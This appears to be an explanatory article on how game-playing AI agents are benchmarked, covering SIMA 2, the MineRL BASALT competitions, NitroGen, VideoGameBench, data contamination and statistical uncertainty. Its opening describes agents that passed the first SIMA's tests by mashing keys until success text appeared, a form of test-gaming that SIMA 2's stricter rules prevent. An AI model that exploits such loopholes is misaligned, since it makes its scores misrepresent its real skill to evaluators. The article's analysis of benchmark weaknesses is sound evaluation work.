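An agent could pass the first SIMA's tests as soon as the right text appeared on the screen. An agent that ran through a forest pressing every key would sometimes pick up wood and pass. SIMA 2's tests prevent this by requiring the text to stay on the screen and, on some tasks, failing an agent that keeps acting after it has finished. The SIMA Team also added many more tasks in which the agent must complete several instructions in a row to pass.

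The first SIMA scored lower under these rules than in its original tests. The rules can lower a score considerably even when the agent's skill is the same. For example, an agent that completes each instruction 70 percent of the time completes a sequence of three only 34 percent of the time ($0.7^3$).

The old and new scores therefore can't be compared, so the team ran both agents under the new rules. SIMA 2's training data included stretches of standing still after a finished task, so some of its advantage may still come from having learned to stop, which is a useful skill but a different one from finding the tree.

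### Asking people which agent did better

When a task has no clear end, it is easier to compare two attempts than to pass or fail one. The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 used this method. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the first one. The organisers chose four Minecraft tasks that are easy to describe in words and very hard to define in code:

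1. Find a cave.
2. Make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
3. Build a pen beside a village house and put a pair of matching animals in it.
4. Build a new house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

The organisers provided recordings of people doing each task but no reward. Teams could use any method. For the final judging, a person watched videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting world and chose the better one, or called a draw.

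Thousands of these choices went into TrueSkill, a rating system. It raises an agent's rating when it wins and lowers it when it loses, by more when the result is a surprise, and it keeps track of how uncertain each rating is. The organisers then put the ratings for each task on a common scale:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,1)}$$

Here $x$ is an agent's rating on the task, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings on that task. Without the 1 in the denominator, a task that every agent failed in the same way would have a tiny $\sigma$, and dividing by it would exaggerate meaningless differences. House-building in 2021 was such a task, with all scores between −0.12 and 0.18.

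#### How far the entrants were from people

In 2022 the teams could start from OpenAI's Minecraft policy, so their agents could already walk around and explore. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the results, including those for two human experts, the organisers' plain behavioural-cloning agent and an agent that acted at random.

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
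|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The winner scored 1.05 points higher than plain cloning and 1.44 points lower than the weaker human. Even finding a cave, which the organisers had meant to be the easy task, was far from solved.

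GoUp's rank is also weak evidence about imitation learning. Its agent walked around using a fine-tuned copy of OpenAI's policy, but it recognised caves, animals and flat ground with networks trained on hand-labelled images and built walls and doors by following scripts. The judges saw only the videos. The organisers had expected such entries and gave separate prizes for interesting research.

An average score can also hide large differences between tasks. Team KAIROS won in 2021 with an average of 0.67, but it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and averaged slightly below zero on the other three.

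#### What the comparisons can and can't show

Milani and several of the same colleagues later turned the competition into a public benchmark. In 2022 the judges also answered more specific questions about each pair of videos, and *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) analyses their answers. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at close to the human rate, so a pass-or-fail test for "made a waterfall" would have put it near human level, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures.

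The authors expect a random agent to do badly on all the specific questions except the one about avoiding harm to the village. An agent that accomplishes nothing rarely breaks anything, so a high score for harmlessness means little unless the agent also completed the task.

Comparisons work badly when the agents are alike. Judges called a draw 80 percent of the time in 2021 and between 28 and 44 percent of the time in 2022, depending on the task. The 2022 agents may have been easier to tell apart, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contract judges with online workers, which may explain some of the change. The top three teams in 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues say that a second round of judging might have ranked them differently. The public leaderboard during the contest used fewer comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final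 one.

Ratings are also meaningful only within the group that produced them. A score of 0.7 in 2022 can't be directly compared with 0.6 in 2021, because the agents had different opponents. Including the same human players and random agent each time gives readers fixed points of comparison.

Judging is also slow. The 3,049 comparisons in 2022 took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each, and the organisers threw out another 417 careless answers. The experience of one 2021 team, NotYourRL, suggests why software can't easily replace the judges. The team trained a network to predict which of two clips was better, assuming that human clips were better than the agent's, the agent's were better than random ones, and later moments were better than earlier ones. The network's predictions matched the labels based on these assumptions more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training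 the agent to score higher with the network produced no visible improvement. The network had probably learned to distinguish humans from bots, which is easier than judging how well a task was done.

### Stopping the clock

To test NVIDIA's NitroGen, Magne and colleagues wrote a program that intercepts the system clock and pauses the game while the network computes its next actions. The program works with any game that uses that clock to keep time, as most do, and lets researchers test slow models on commercial games without changing the games' code.

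Pausing and resuming a game many times a second might disturb its physics, so the team ran a replay test. They recorded people's inputs during five minutes of play in each of several games, choosing parts without random events such as unpredictable enemies. They then replayed these inputs from the same starting position, once in real time and once with frequent pauses of random length.

Both replays visibly drifted from the original, after about one minute in games with joystick movement and about three minutes in games with only buttons. Pausing didn't change these times, so Magne and colleagues concluded that small errors build up with or without pauses and that pausing is harmless.

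This is good evidence for the first minute. Once a replay drifts, it can't show whether pausing changes anything, and NitroGen's tasks typically last a few minutes. The test also left out random enemy behaviour, although 11 of the team's 30 tasks are fights.

Pausing the game while the agent computes removes part of the challenge, even if it leaves the game itself unchanged. Suppose an enemy raises a sword and strikes 300 milliseconds later. If the game is paused, a network that needs ten seconds to choose an action can still dodge, as long as it receives a frame showing the raised sword. In live play, the sword would strike before the network had chosen. Tests that pause the game therefore measure how well an agent chooses without testing whether it can choose in time. Magne and colleagues left live play for future work.

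#### Does pausing help slow models?

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on ten games from the 1990s, played in real time. The models responded so slowly that the situation had often changed by the time they acted, so a second version, VideoGameBench Lite, pauses while the model thinks. The best models of early 2025 completed 0.48 percent of the real-time version and 1.6 percent of the paused one.

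Pausing may not have helped the models at all, even though their average scores roughly tripled. In the live version, each of the two best models scored in only one game, *Kirby's Dream Land*, where it reached a checkpoint worth 4.8 percent. Averaged over ten games, that is 0.48 percent. The paused version has three test games, so the same 4.8 percent averages to 1.6. A model that reached only that checkpoint in both versions would get exactly these scores.

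### Comparing agents with people

Human scores depend heavily on the conditions. Some of SIMA 2's tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and experienced players often ran out of time. According to the SIMA Team, the players were slow to notice that a task had begun, were held up by equipment delays, or couldn't work the menus as fast as the agent. The team also reports human scores without time limits, which are higher, and calls them a rough upper bound. SIMA 2 comes close to the timed human scores but falls further short of the untimed ones.

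People learn new games quickly, so when the SIMA Team compared agents with people on games that neither had played, it counted only first attempts. Each person can therefore supply only a few usable attempts per game, and a precise baseline needs many people.

The choice of people to compare an agent with matters as much. BASALT's two human experts were among its authors. Jiang and colleagues recruited 15 people who were new to their 50 web games and who made 69.4 percent progress on average. On GameWorld, another set of browser games, the published human figure is 82.6 percent, but it comes from an expert. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 62 and 65 percent on both sets, so it appears to be close to people on Jiang and colleagues' games and far behind them on GameWorld. The games differ as well, and most models scored higher on GameWorld, which makes the comparison with first-time players look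 even more lenient.

The human average also depends on the mix of tasks. The 15 players succeeded at 76.5 percent of the tasks labelled easy and 11.8 percent of those labelled very hard. An agent would therefore need a much higher score to reach "human level" on a benchmark made mostly of easy tasks than on one made mostly of hard ones.

### Has the model read the guide?

General-purpose models are trained on data from the web, including guides, wikis and videos about popular games. This training may give an agent built on such a model the recipe for a pickaxe or a boss's location before it first plays the game. That is useful to someone who wants help with Minecraft, but it weakens any claim that the agent can handle unfamiliar games.

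Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Random worlds.** Minecraft generates a new landscape each time, so an agent can't have memorised the map. It can still know the recipes and the monsters.
- **Recent games.** The SIMA Team chose ASKA partly because it was new. But *SIMA 2* appeared about a year and a half after the game, which left time for guides and videos to spread, so how new the game was to Gemini depends on when Google collected its training data.
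- **Secret games.** Three of VideoGameBench's ten games are secret and run on a private server. Developers can't tune a model for games they can't name, although testing a commercial model usually means sending pictures of the game to the company that runs it.
- **New games.** *AI GameStore*, a 2026 benchmark by Lance Ying and colleagues, uses 100 games that software generated with some human involvement. Jiang and colleagues list it among their related work.

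VideoGameBench's seven public games are classics such as *Doom II* and *Pokémon Crystal*, and its checkpoints come from walkthrough videos on YouTube. A model could therefore have trained on the same videos used to score it. This hardly mattered in 2025, because the models scored almost nothing, but it would matter for a model that did well.

### How many attempts are enough?

Magne and colleagues tested NitroGen on three tasks in each of ten games, with five attempts at each task. That makes 15 attempts per game. Suppose it succeeds in nine of them, or 60 percent. The Wilson interval is a standard way to find which true success rates are compatible with such a result:

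$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p} = 0.6$ is the observed success rate, $n = 15$ is the number of attempts, and $z = 1.96$ gives 95 percent confidence. The interval runs from about 36 to 80 percent, so nine successes in 15 could have come from an agent that fails nearly two-thirds of the time or from one that succeeds about four times in five.

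| Observed | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (one task) | 23% to 88% |
| 9 of 15 (one game) | 36% to 80% |
| 90 of 150 (all ten games) | 52% to 67% |

The average over all ten games is much more reliable than any single game's figure, and a ranking of the games would be mostly guesswork. The team would need about 370 attempts at a game to estimate its rate to within five percentage points either way, which is a lot of work when people have to judge every attempt.

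The formula treats the 15 attempts as independent draws from one pool, but they aren't. If NitroGen always succeeded at one task and always failed at another, repeating those two tasks would add no information. Its performance on other tasks in the same game would then be uncertain because it had tried only three tasks.

Repeated attempts also don't measure how much the results would change if the team trained the model again, which weakens the robot comparisons too. Zhang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per game and justified this with repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on three games, which varied little. But nearly every score in their live test was zero, and scores vary little when an agent always fails. Jiang and colleagues have better support for testing each task once. When they repeated their whole evaluation with four random seeds, the standard deviation of their models'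 average progress was at most 2.5 points, far less than the gains they report.

### Do the benchmarks test live 3D play?

An agent that learned from gameplay video is supposed to be good at controlling a 3D game continuously in real time, but few of the tests measure exactly that.

| Test | Games | Who or what scores | 3D | Does the game wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT | Minecraft, four tasks | People comparing videos | Yes | Yes |
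| VideoGameBench | 10 from the 1990s | Match with walkthrough frames | Two of the seven public games | No, except in the Lite version |
| NitroGen's tests | 10 commercial games | People | Five games | Yes |
| SIMA 2's tests | Research worlds and commercial games | State, screen text and people | Yes | No |
| Jiang and colleagues' PlayerBench | 50 web games | Internal state | A minority, as the collection is mostly 2D | Yes |

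VideoGameBench comes close with *Doom II* and the racing game *The Need for Speed*, but all seven models scored zero in both, so the scores can't distinguish a fairly good agent from a poor one. This is partly because of how the benchmark scores play. A program reduces each frame to a short code, compares it with the codes of checkpoint frames from a walkthrough, and counts a close match as reaching the checkpoint. The score is how far into the walkthrough that checkpoint comes, so an agent that gets most of the way to the first checkpoint still scores zero. The team also scored the attempts by hand in finer steps and confirmed that the models had not got past the very beginning.

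Matching frames works well for a title screen, which looks the same for everyone, but much less well in the middle of a 3D level, where the picture depends on where the player is standing and looking. Checking the game's internal state would solve this, but it requires access to the game's code, which is one reason so many recent benchmarks use small browser games.

SIMA 2's tests are the best match for live 3D control because they cover several commercial games and require the agent to act while the game runs. But Google DeepMind licensed those games for the project, so other researchers can't simply download the tests and run their own agents on them.
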